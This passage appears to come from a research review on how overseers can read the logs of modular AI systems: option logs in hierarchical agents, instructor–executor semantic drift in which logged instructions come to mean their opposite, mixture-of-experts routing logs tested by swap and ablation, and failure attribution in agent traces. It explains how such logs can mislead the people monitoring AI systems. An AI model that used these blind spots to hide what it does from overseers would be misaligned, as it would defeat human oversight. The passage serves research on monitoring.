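| Ant | 1.60 | 2.22 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Quadruped | 1.55 | 2.23 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

Hiding the target improved both measures for every body, but the separation scores stayed below zero, so the options still overlapped heavily. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that several options can represent the same skill. The ball's options could be interpreted as pushing forward or turning at different rates, which are again descriptions of movements.

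Information hiding also helps oversight, because a target that the sub-policies can't read can affect the agent's movements only through the upper level's choices. If two runs have the same starting state and random draws but different targets, the first difference in movement must follow a difference in the option log. If the sub-policies could read the target, the same option might take the agent to the kitchen in one run and the garage in the other, with identical log entries. Hiding the target probably makes the agent less flexible, because the sub-policies can't adapt their movements to it.

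Named sub-tasks make the biggest difference to readability, since people choose the names before training. In the agent that Xu and Fekri built, an option stops only when the agent achieves its named subgoal, so an overseer can check a completed log entry against what happened. The agent also learns rules about what each subgoal requires. One rule, in plain words, is that the agent can get from room X to room Y through a lock if it has the key of the same colour.

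The agent needed about 40% less experience than an ordinary hierarchical agent and 30% less than an earlier symbolic one. But a human expert had to write the vocabulary of objects and relations, and the environment had to supply the truth value of each statement. These requirements may be realistic for a game with coloured keys, but would be much harder to meet for a household robot with a camera. Wulfmeier and colleagues add that hand-made interfaces between levels can limit what an agent can do.

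Xu and Fekri assume that using readable rules automatically makes an agent interpretable, and their experiments measure only learning speed and generalisation. The rules describe what the agent can do and what will follow, but the upper level chooses among subgoals by Q-values. A reader can therefore learn why the agent was able to enter the red room, but not why it preferred that room to the blue one. Saulières cites work by Rietz and colleagues (2023) that combines a hierarchy with reward decomposition, which could help explain such preferences.

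### Upper levels that give instructions in words

The upper level can send a sentence instead of an option number. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied agents in which an *instructor* writes messages such as "attack with dragon" and an *executor* turns them into actions. If developers train the two parts together and reward only success, ordinary words can take on private meanings between them, which Jacob and colleagues call *semantic drift*. A log of these messages may then mislead a reader who takes the words in their usual sense.

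They show how it happens in a tiny game. The instructor sees a symbol that determines whether the red or the blue button earns a reward, and it sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor reads the message and pushes a button. Let p be the probability that the instructor sends the correct message, and q the probability that the executor obeys the message it receives. Training changes them in proportion to these amounts:

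change in p: q − ½

change in q: p − ½

If p + q starts below 1, both probabilities end at zero. Suppose the executor starts out mostly obedient (q = 0.6) but the instructor is usually wrong (p = 0.3). The executor earns more by doing the opposite of each instruction, and it learns to do this before the instructor corrects itself. Wrong messages then earn the instructor more reward, so it keeps sending them. The pair finishes with a perfect score, and every instruction in the log is the opposite of what the executor does.

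Jacob and colleagues prove that a second task can prevent this. They add a second instructor for a game with the rewards reversed, and both instructors share one executor. If the instructors start with the same habits, their influences on the executor cancel out at first. Each instructor adapts to the meanings the executor already gives the words, which reinforces the ordinary meanings. The proof requires an executor that initially follows instructions more often than not, and it covers only these very simple agents.

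Their larger experiment used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build and command armies. The instructor chose from 500 common instructions written by people, so every line of a log would be normal English even if its meaning had drifted. Imitating human players gave the agent a win rate of 30.3%. Joint training raised this to 65.7%, and to 76.5% when it used three versions of the game.

The researchers tested for drift by giving the executors random instructions and checking which units they built. "Swordman" drifted towards "spearman" more than most words did. Spearmen are slightly stronger overall in this game, so an executor that misread the instruction tended to win more often. Multitask training, on three versions of the game instead of one, reduced the measured drift by about a third, from 2.98 to 1.98, where drift is the probability of building the wrong unit summed over unit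 types. It usually improved play too, but on one version of the game the multitask agent won 79.4% of the time, against 82.2% for an agent trained only on that version.

An overseer can run the same kind of test on a single log entry. Restore the saved state in which the instructor wrote "build swordman", change the instruction to "build spearman", and compare what the executor does:

| After "build swordman" | After "build spearman" | Likely explanation |
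|---|---|---|
| swordman | spearman | the instruction drives the action and the words keep their usual meanings |
| spearman | swordman | the instruction drives the action, but the meanings have switched |
| spearman | spearman | the executor ignores the instruction here or treats the two words as synonyms |

Trying "build archer" would help separate the two explanations in the last row. If the executor builds an archer, it reads the instruction. If it builds another spearman, it may be acting on the state of the game, which it also observes. The tester also has to check that the new action matches the new words, because checking only whether an edit changes the action would miss the reversed meanings in the second row.

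Jacob and colleagues also replaced whole instructors. On one version of the game, the multitask executor won 88.3% of the time with an instructor trained for that version and 33.2% with random instructions. The instructions therefore affected the outcome, even though the meanings of some words had drifted.

A further comparison suggests that longer joint training makes the parts more dependent on each other. The researchers paired executors with an instructor trained only to imitate people, which therefore used words as people do. For the executor trained on one version of the game, this swap reduced the win rate from 65.7% to 48.4%. After three times as much training, the drop was larger, from 86.9% to 59.2%. The imitating instructor was probably also a worse strategist, so not all of either drop is due to drift.

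Rewarding both parts for the same result while they adapt to each other pushes them towards private meanings. A language-model orchestrator that sends instructions to a fixed calculator or search engine can't cause drift in the tool. But if developers train the orchestrator and its workers together on task success, they create the conditions under which Jacob and colleagues found drift. Fluent instructions in the log are then no evidence that their meanings haven't drifted.

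## Measurements and interventions on mixture-of-experts routing

Routers in mixture-of-experts models produce far longer logs than the arbiters of small agents, and these logs identify the modules, called experts, only by number. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight language model that several research groups have studied, has 48 layers of 128 experts and runs eight experts per layer for every token, which makes 384 selections per token. To find out what each expert does, researchers first recorded which tokens it receives. More recently they have also removed experts and forced tokens onto other routes, and the results often don't support what the recordings seemed to show.

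### From scores to a choice of experts

A router is usually a single table of weights with one row per expert. It multiplies each row by the token's representation x to get a score, keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1:

score of expert i: sᵢ = wᵢ · x

weight of a selected expert: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over the selected experts j

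Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and the router selects the top two. Calculated over the selected experts only, the weights are 0.73 for the first and 0.27 for the second. (Some models calculate the weights over all the experts before selecting any.) The third expert misses selection by 0.1, and a slightly different sentence could put it in the second expert's place. A log of which experts were selected would then show a change of route, although the first expert still had most of the weight.

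Training gives the router little information about the experts it passes over. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* that the prediction loss depends only on the experts that ran, so it does not reflect whether another expert would have done better on the same token.

To test how much the choice of experts matters, researchers took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the final layer's eight experts with other sets of eight, 32 sets in all, sampled from the experts the router scored highest. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the solution's actual next token with each set.

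On 79% of tokens, the alternative routes gave the correct token an average probability above 0.9, so the choice of route hardly mattered. On the hardest 7%, where that average was 0.5 or lower, the router's own route was the best of the 33 routes only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a route picked at random. The best route raised the correct token's probability from 40.2% to 60.6% on average.

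Some of that improvement comes from hindsight, since anyone who picks the best of 33 routes after seeing the answer will find a better one. But retraining only the final layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, shifted the model's success rates on competition mathematics, so the router seems to have been capable of choosing some of the good routes. A log entry showing that the router chose expert 12 is weak evidence that expert 12 suited the token, especially on hard tokens, where the choice matters most.

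### How load balancing spreads topics across experts

Developers have two reasons to spread tokens evenly. Without some pressure towards balance, a few experts get most of the training, as Shazeer and colleagues found. The experts of a large model also often sit on different chips, and a chip whose expert gets too many tokens holds up the others. The usual remedy is an extra loss term, which Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, write as:

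balancing loss = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ, summed over all N experts

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. The loss's effect on an expert's specialism depends on which tokens count towards the shares. For example, a router that picks one of four experts for each token might confidently send each of four equally long documents (computer code, a contract, a poem and a recipe) to a different expert. Over all four documents, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is ¼ and the loss is 1, the value for perfect balance. But within the recipe alone, one expert receives every token, so the loss is 4, the worst possible value.

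Most open-source training software calculated the load-balancing loss within a *micro-batch*, which often contains only a few documents. In a model with four experts, for example, this pushed the router to divide a recipe among all four, so none could specialise in recipes. Qiu and colleagues instead calculated each expert's share over the *global batch*, the hundreds of documents that the model processes between updates. On mathematical text, many experts then had selection frequencies above 0.2, whereas none had exceeded 0.15 with micro-batch balancing.

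In this case, the change that gave experts clearer topics also improved the models' performance. A 15-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 48.07 to 54.28, and the extra communication slowed training by less than 3%.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes a method that balances load without the extra loss term, but removing that term does not by itself avoid the problem. When Qiu and colleagues tried the method, it also worked better with balance counted over the larger batch. The 2024 paper also stresses that, when experts are on different devices, efficiency depends on balance within each computation step. Developers may therefore still have a practical reason to balance over small groups of tokens, even though this makes the log somewhat harder to read.

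### What an expert's number tells a reader

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested whether each expert has one topic or handles a collection of narrow and mostly unrelated subjects, which the paper calls *superposed specialisation*. If each expert had one topic, a person could label all 128 experts and read the log as a list of topics.

Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a token's representation as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. People can often describe these features in words, such as "medical conditions". For each expert, the researchers found the 20 features that best predicted its selection, described each feature, and grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one cluster if it had a single topic, and into about 16.6 clusters if features were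 assigned at random.

The average was 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in the last layer of the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B. The experts therefore have some thematic coherence, but far too little to label each with a single topic. One expert, for example, responded to C and C++ preprocessor directives and also to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce experts that each handle a mixture of unrelated subjects. Code and recipes rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both without the computations interfering. Balancing the load across experts within each micro-batch also leaves each expert with small parts of many subjects.

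Their method, RouterInterp, writes a longer description that lists an expert's various triggers. To score a description, they gave another language model 100 passages, 15 in which the router had selected the expert for some token and 85 in which it had not. The model had to judge from the description alone which passages fit. The score is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is how often the expert ran in the passages the model marked as fitting. Recall is how often the model marked passages in which the expert ran. Marking every passage would score 0.26. On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp's descriptions scored 0.49, and a list of the words that most often go to each expert scored 0.30. On OLMoE, the scores were 0.60 and 0.34.

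A score of 0.49 is a clear improvement but still a rough guide. Precision on gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.47 and recall 0.64. At those rates, a reader would mark about 20 of the 100 passages, about ten of them correctly, and miss about five others that should have been marked.

### A dispute about labels

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion in *The Expert Strikes Back*, arguing that a whole expert is a sensible unit of interpretation. They argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains or particular words. For example, one expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another in an earlier layer continues patents and legal documents.

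Herbst and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts from a few neurons at a time. A single neuron in an expert was often enough, whereas models without experts tended to spread a concept over many neurons. The difference was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts for each token.

They also had a language model write a one-sentence label for every expert in 14 layers across three models. Most labels got an F1 score above 0.8, far above RouterInterp's scores, but the tests were very different:

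| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with the expert | those where its output was largest | those where the router selected it |
| Passages with and without the expert | 10 and 10 | 15 and 85 |
| Score for marking every passage | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Reported score | above 0.8 for most experts | 0.49 and 0.60 on average |

Lasy and colleagues applied their own stricter test to the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues. The method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE, it scored lower than the word list, and 19% of its labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

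The two groups are partly describing different things. An expert can close LaTeX brackets whenever it contributes most and still run on thousands of other tokens. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts have only one role, and they recommend treating labels as tentative. The groups disagree about whether a single short label is good enough. For someone reading a log it usually isn't, because the log gets an entry every time the router selects the expert, even when the expert adds little. A label based on the largest contributions would mislead the reader about most of those entries, unless the log also recorded the size of each contribution.

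Short labels might still work better in sparser models. Herbst and colleagues got their highest scores on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 6% of its experts per token, while Lasy and colleagues tested only models that run 12.5%.

A third possibility is to examine sequences of experts instead of single ones. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) recorded the top-scoring expert at each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with identical paths tended to share a meaning. For example, "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents followed one path, and brand names such as Adidas and McDonald followed another. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took visibly different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes, or marked a type in computer code.

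Paths are probably the better unit for a log, but nobody could label them all. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths, so a reader would often find one that no researcher had seen before.

### Removing experts

Herbst and colleagues checked whether experts affect the output as their labels predict. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote sentences in which the label predicted that the expert would promote a certain word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word's score. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. But they measured contributions without removing any experts, so the test can't show whether other experts would have compensated for a missing one.

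Engmann and colleagues removed experts one token at a time to learn whether routing statistics identify the experts that matter, as developers assume when they delete seldom-used experts to shrink a model. They tested four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, its average weight when selected, the average size of its output, and how much that output varies.

The test covered five layers in each of three models: OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At each of 200 tokens per layer, it ranked the active experts by one statistic. It then removed the top-ranked expert and recorded the change in next-token loss, and did the same with the bottom-ranked one. If the statistic is a good guide to an expert's importance, removing the top-ranked expert should increase the loss more.

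None of the four statistics passed at any of the five layers in any of the three models, a total of 60 tests. The effect size, measured as Cohen's d (here the average difference in harm divided by the standard deviation of the differences), stayed below 0.23 in every test, and its sign varied from layer to layer.

Engmann and colleagues then ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them on that token. In OLMoE's last layer, this ranking did predict harm, but the effect was still small (d = 0.231). If the differences were normally distributed, the expert with the larger weight would matter more on about 59% of tokens.

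The contrast between the two results is also weaker than it appears. One of the 60 tests, in Qwen1.5-MoE's last layer, reached d = 0.222. Engmann and colleagues discounted it because a second statistical test, less sensitive to extreme values, gave p = 0.036, which missed the corrected threshold. The OLMoE result also missed its corrected threshold of 0.01 on the second test, with p = 0.019, so the one success is less well established than the failure of the 60 tests.

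A further experiment helps explain the failure. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of a layer's eight active experts, starting with those that had the largest weights. In the six layers they tested, the average increase in loss with seven experts gone was:

| Layer (of 0 to 15) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in loss | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

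An increase of 0.083 means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 8%. For the last layer, the fall was about 35%. Most entries from the earlier layers would therefore fail a swap test if swapped individually, because the rest of the network compensates for almost any change to one layer.

In the last layer, the median increase was below 0.02, so even that layer's experts hardly mattered for most tokens. But for the worst-affected 5% of tokens, the probability of the correct word fell to 7% of its original value or less. In layer 9, it fell to about half or less for the worst-affected 5%. An investigator therefore can't assume that a particular entry was unimportant just because most entries are, and the routing statistics don't show which ones to check.

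In Qwen1.5-MoE, experts with larger router weights tended to change the token's representation more, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74 in the layers tested. But a large change to the representation often has little effect on the next word.

### A changed route and a changed input

Suppose an overseer compares two logs from the same model, one from a run whose prompt included a worked example and one from a run without it. The model gave different answers, and the router chose different experts. The worked example also changed the representations that the experts received, so the overseer can't conclude from this comparison that the change of experts changed the answer.

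Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, separate the two. Let T be the run with the worked example and S the run without it. Write gⱼ for the weight of expert j (zero if the router didn't select it), h for the token's representation, and fⱼ(h) for the expert's output. The change in the experts' combined output splits exactly into two terms:

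total change = A + B

routing term: A = Σ (gⱼᵀ − gⱼˢ) fⱼ(hˢ)

content term: B = Σ gⱼᵀ (fⱼ(hᵀ) − fⱼ(hˢ))

The routing term, A, is the change in output when the representation from run S passes through the mixture of experts from run T instead of its own. The content term, B, is the further change when the mixture stays as it is in run T and the representation changes from run S's to run T's. In an invented example, two experts output 2 and 4 in run S, and 3 and 6 in run T. The router's weights go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, and the combined output rises from 2.4 to 4.5. Of this increase of 2.1, the routing term accounts for −0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 0.6, and the content term for 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

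The content term was 1.6 to 4.1 times as large as the routing term in all seven models that Caruzzo and colleagues measured. In three models answering medical questions, they then added only the routing term to the run without the worked example, at every mixture-of-experts layer. This changed the model's first choice of next token in 3.1–4.0% of cases, less than half as often as including the worked example did.

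Random noise of the same size as the routing term produced 58–74% as many changes, so most of the routing term's effect came from its size rather than from which experts had gained or lost weight. The content term outperformed random noise of its own size by a factor of at least 5.6, compared with at most about 2 for the routing term.

The split is somewhat arbitrary, because one could equally calculate the routing term with the new representation. The two versions are nearly the same size but point in noticeably different directions, and Caruzzo and colleagues tested only one. Their result also covers only one kind of change to the prompt. Still, the result is a good reason not to explain a difference between two answers by a difference in their routing logs.

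### Router scores that contain an answer without passing it on

Routing records can also contain useful information that has little to do with how routing affects the model. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) had nine models judge whether a given step in a written solution was correct. In the eight models whose internal values were recorded, a simple classifier used the router's scores to predict whether the step was correct. Given a wrong step and a correct step picked at random, it ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 80–88% of the time, compared with 74% for a classifier that saw only the words of the step.

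Du and colleagues then replaced the router's scores at every layer with scores recorded on a different solution, leaving the text unchanged. In all nine models, this moved the verdict towards the one that would have been right for the other solution, and did so more than random changes of the same size. The router's scores seem to contain information about correctness that the model uses.

However, disruption alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's preference for "incorrect" over "correct" is −1 on a correct step and +1 on a wrong one. Any intervention that disrupts the model might shrink these to −0.5 and +0.5. Both preferences would then move towards the other solution's label, even if the inserted scores contained no information about correctness.

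Du and colleagues tested whether the router transmits a judgement of correctness by running the same text twice, once with router scores from a correct step in another problem and once with scores from a wrong step. If it does, the wrong step's scores should push the verdict further towards "incorrect". They did so reliably in only one of the nine models, gpt-oss-20b. When the researchers instead replaced the token's whole representation after one layer, the difference appeared in eight of the nine, so the test could detect it. That replacement changes much more of the computation than swapping the router scores does, but it also covered only one layer and one token.

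An overseer who only wants to predict errors could use router scores to flag doubtful reasoning steps without knowing whether the scores cause anything. The token's full representation works slightly better for this, so the main advantage of the router's log is its smaller size. But the overseer can't treat a suspicious routing pattern as the reason for the verdict, or expect to fix the verdict by correcting the route.

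### Experts that do what their labels say

The best evidence for meaningful expert labels comes from small models built to make such labels possible. The model in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) has 1,024 tiny experts in each of eight layers. Each expert responds to one pattern in the token's representation and adds one fixed pattern to it, with varying strength. Because the added pattern is fixed, researchers can calculate in advance which words it makes more likely. One expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes "London", "Paris" and "Berlin".

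The router also differs from the usual kind in that it gives every token and expert a position in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. A reader can therefore inspect an expert's position without running text through the model.

Ternovtsii and Bilak tested the labels in several ways:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Move tokens towards an expert for time words | median rise of 321% in the probability of time words, over 44 prompts |
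| Block an expert for time words | fall of 33.7% |
| Block an expert for place names | fall of 23.2% |
| Rewrite the output of the place-name expert | fall of 45.8%, with no change on unrelated prompts |
| Block an expert for numbers or for linking words | almost no change |

These results are much stronger than a label that fits some examples. An overseer who saw the time expert in the log could say what it had added to the output, and could check by blocking it. The last row doesn't contradict this, because the router rarely selected those two experts on the test prompts, as a log would have shown, and an expert that isn't selected can't affect the output.

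The same point weakens one of the controls. Blocking a randomly chosen expert changed nothing, but only a handful of the 1,024 experts in each layer were running, so a random one would almost never have been active. Blocking a different active expert would have been a fairer comparison.

Only about 15% of the experts were clear specialists, and about 65% still mixed several meanings. The models had at most 84 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Qwen3-30B-A3B, and learned only from Wikipedia text. Experts behind an ordinary router also responded to steering, so the special router wasn't essential for control, but it made the right expert easier for people to find.

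Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tried something similar on the full-sized Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the paths that Ye and colleagues had described. They identified the experts that a certain kind of token uses most often, then raised those experts' scores so that the router would select them. When they put a colon from computer code on the path for clock times, digits made up 79% of the model's output, compared with 9% normally and 2% on a random path.

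Paths for topics had a subtler effect. Routing through experts that usually handle Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as on a random path, but their total probability was still only 0.8%. A path for money also made money words more probable, but the model's text contained no more of them than before.

Athmaram and colleagues traced part of the difference to repetition. Steering only the first four tokens was enough to turn 60% of the output into digits, because each digit makes another digit more likely. They suspect that topic words don't reinforce themselves in this way. An investigator might therefore find the cause of a page of digits in a few log entries near the start, while the later entries mostly reflect digits already on the page.

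The effect depended on the experts' weights as well as on which experts were selected. Forcing the selection gave each expert a weight of about 0.96, whereas a top expert normally gets about 0.42. With the weight set to 0.42, the religion experts still made religious words 3.5 times as likely as usual, although the result on a separate list of religious words was not statistically reliable. With an equal share of one-eighth, the effect vanished. These two cases would look identical in a log that recorded the eight selected experts but not their weights.

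### Which routers keep informative logs

The experts must first differ enough for the choice between them to matter. Caruzzo and colleagues examined one model that its developer assembled from four versions of the same original network. Its router shifted its weights about as much as other routers do, but the routing term made up only 1.1–1.4% of the layer's output, compared with 8.5–13.9% in seven jointly trained models. The four experts were probably so alike that switching between them changed very little. Separately trained experts aren't always this similar. Morrison and colleagues' tool-use expert more than doubled the tool-use score, so it evidently did something the others couldn't.

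The experts' output must also be a substantial part of what later layers receive. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the routing term was about 13% of a mixture-of-experts layer's output but only 2% of the running representation to which the model adds that output. In OLMoE, it was 5.6% of the running representation. These shares can help an overseer decide where to look first, though they did not predict which of three models would change its output most.

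Some training choices should make log entries easier to interpret. Balancing expert load over large, varied batches lets experts specialize by subject, and activating a smaller fraction of experts seems to make each one more specialized. If developers also trained routers on the results of routes not taken, as Yoon and colleagues did for one layer, a high router score would be better evidence that an expert suited the token.

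A saved list of a router's scores contains everything the router could use from a token's representation, since anything that affects no score can't affect the selection. Ye and colleagues split the representation into the part that affects the scores and the remainder. They found that, in the middle layers, the first part contains little about which language or word the token is, and most of that information is in the remainder. Someone reading the scores is therefore unlikely to recover the text.

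Saving only the selected experts' weights loses useful information. When Du and colleagues gave their classifier only those weights, its success at ranking wrong steps above correct ones fell from 80–88% to 69–79%. But saving every score for Qwen3-30B-A3B means storing 6,144 numbers per token (48 layers × 128 experts), or about 12 million for a 2,000-token text, which is too many for a person to read directly.

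It is more practical to save only what an exact replay needs, recompute the routing scores later, and run swap tests on the few tokens under investigation. For most tokens in the models studied so far, such a test would probably show that the choice of experts at any one layer made little difference.

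## Benchmarks and experiments on tool-using agents' traces

Most of a tool-using agent's log is ordinary language, so people can read it without first working out what each numbered expert does. But the log contains both software-generated records and text that a language model wrote about its own work, and these can contradict each other.

Suppose a user asks an agent for the temperature in London. The orchestrator, a language model, chooses a weather tool and hands the result to a worker that writes the answer. The log of a run like this, which researchers usually call a *trace*, might contain these entries:

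| Entry | Example | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Input | instructions, the question and the messages so far | software |
| Stated reason | "I should look up the current weather in London" | orchestrator |
| Requested call | weather tool, city = London | orchestrator |
| Executed call | weather tool, city = London | software |
| Result | 14 °C | tool |
| Hand-off | result sent to the answer writer | software |
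| Answer | "It is 14 °C in London" | worker |

In some of the experiments below, the executed call differed from the requested one, and in others the requested call never ran, although the two look redundant here.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected traces without changing the agents' own code. A program placed between each agent and its language model saved every request and response, along with any tool calls and results it could observe. The researchers also kept the agents' instructions, lists of tools and program code. The name of the component that acted was the least secure field, because they extracted it by matching text patterns, such as a message that starts with "Planner:". A log meant to show which module acted would be safer if the software that starts each module recorded the module's name.

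*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the links between entries by origin. *Instrumented* links come from the software as it runs, such as the link between a call and its result. *Inferred* links are judgements that a person or a model makes afterwards. *Declared* links are the agent's own reports, such as a citation or a stated reason, and the paper rates these as the weakest.

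Claims about responsibility are inferred. Overseers usually want to know whether one step depended on another, and that link is nearly always inferred too. One exception is a step that the software itself starts in response to an event, because the software can then log the trigger directly. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed descriptions of monitoring systems, also found no mention of any protection against someone editing the trace later.

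### Finding the step that went wrong

The most direct test of a trace's usefulness is whether a reader can find the cause of a failure in it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first benchmark for this, called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems, all on questions that required several steps of research or tool use. For each run, a reader has to name the responsible agent and the *decisive* step:

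step t is decisive if the run failed and would have succeeded with the mistake at t corrected

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. The definition resembles a swap test that substitutes a correct action instead of another module's action, but it also assumes that the agent's later actions are adjusted to be correct. Read literally, it makes the first mistake decisive whenever the task was still solvable at that point, even if the real agent would later have made another fatal mistake.

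Three experts assigned the labels by reading the logs, visiting the websites the agents had used, and discussing difficult cases, without rerunning the agents. This took them about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their own labels.

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the mistake in each log by reading it whole, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of runs, and the best method for identifying the decisive step was right in 14.2%. On the long logs of Magentic-One, a hand-built agent with an orchestrator and a fixed team of workers, the best step accuracy was 8.8%.

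Chen and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was the logs. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it had read, and they judged that this made at least 21% of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full traces. They come from Magentic-One, from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and from SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose planning and tool-use parts count as components. Chen and colleagues then removed information from the traces to see how much it mattered to a reader based on GPT-4o:

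| What the reader received | Found the component | Found the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| full trace | 66% | 30% |
| no descriptions of the agents and system | 57% | 23% |
| no inputs | 56% | 19% |
| neither | 54% | 17% |
| full trace, plus the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 76%" from full traces. This is the relative increase from 17% to 30%, a gain of 13 percentage points. Even with the full log, the reader named the wrong step in 70% of the runs.

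A worker's inputs matter because its mistakes can start elsewhere. If a worker gives the wrong departure time, it may have misread the timetable, or the orchestrator may have sent it a summary that left out the date. The worker's output could be identical in both cases, so anyone who saves only the outputs of an agent's parts will have trouble telling whether the error came from the worker or from its instructions.

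A score of 30% is still much better than random guessing. *ReCast* (2026) reuses 175 of these failures, which average 25.1 candidate steps, and a random guess among 25 steps is right 4% of the time. But if decisive steps tend to occur in the same part of a run, such as near the start, a reader might do quite well by always picking a step from that part, without understanding the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) treats position as the main confounder in these tests and reports accuracy as the gain over a baseline that uses only position.

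The experts also disagreed with each other on some cases before discussing them. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of the reader's errors are therefore probably on cases that the experts first labelled differently.

The two benchmarks can blame different agents for the same failed run. Suppose a search worker reports a false date at step 3, and a verifier meant to catch such mistakes approves it at step 5. Zhang and colleagues' definition makes the search worker responsible, because correcting step 3 would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because they look for the point at which failure became inevitable and count the run as recoverable until the verifier misses the error. A developer may want to repair both agents, but the choice of definition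 matters a great deal when deciding who should pay for the damage, and logs cannot settle which definition to use.

Mistakes by arbiters seem to be especially hard to find. Orchestrators and planners caused 18–29% of the failures in TraceElephant. In Magentic-One, the decisive steps were concentrated near the start, where the orchestrator makes its plan and assigns the work. Chen and colleagues found that the reader's accuracy was 8% on that agent's early decisive steps, 19% on the middle ones and 52% on the late ones. They suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible problem until a later step fails, whereas a late failure usually leaves direct evidence, such as two sources that contradict each other.

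Rerunning the system raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. The method picked up to three suspect steps from the trace. It then replayed the run up to each one, changed the input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and checked whether the next three steps went as expected. Chen and colleagues stopped after three steps because longer continuations become noisier and because many tasks would have failed anyway. The method therefore tests whether a correction improves the next few steps, but not whether the run would have succeeded.

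### Newer scores

Accuracy has improved since then, mostly through better methods of directing a language model's attention to the right part of the trace. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small network to score every agent and step for signs of a fault, then gave those scores to a language model as hints. On Who&When, the results were:

| Reader | Found the agent | Found the decisive step |
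|---|---|---|
| best methods in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's hints | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| ASCon alone | 45.7% | 20.1% |

The last row shows how much less accurate a trained reader can be on unfamiliar runs. On test runs from the collection it trained on, ASCon found the agent at fault in 81.0% of cases and the decisive step in 63.3%. On Who&When, where the agents and failures were unfamiliar, its step accuracy was less than a third as high. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had also beaten language-model readers on Who&When, using a small trained network that took about a fifth of the time. But when Jiang and colleagues tested StepFinder on unfamiliar runs, it found only 19.0% of the decisive steps. An overseer who buys a trained fault-finder should test it on failures of their own agent.

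*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 50.0% accuracy in identifying the step at fault and 72.3% in identifying the agent, after a filter removed irrelevant parts of each trace before the language model read it. *VERSE* (2026) found that reading a coding agent's trace reveals the kind of failure much more reliably than its location. In 22.6% of 208 failed runs, its top choice matched a step that people had flagged, compared with 9.7% for a random choice.

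It may be a mistake to ask which single step caused a failure. TRAIL, a collection of traces described in *CatchBench* (2026), has 841 labelled errors in 148 runs, or nearly six per run. When *VERSE* injected two faults into runs that had originally succeeded, 81.0% failed, more than with either fault alone. If two mistakes both contribute to a failure and only one is labelled as the cause, a reader who names the other hasn't misunderstood the failure.

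For now, the step an automated reader flags is best treated as the first place to run a replay. The flag is useful when a trace has dozens of steps, but it isn't enough to close an investigation.

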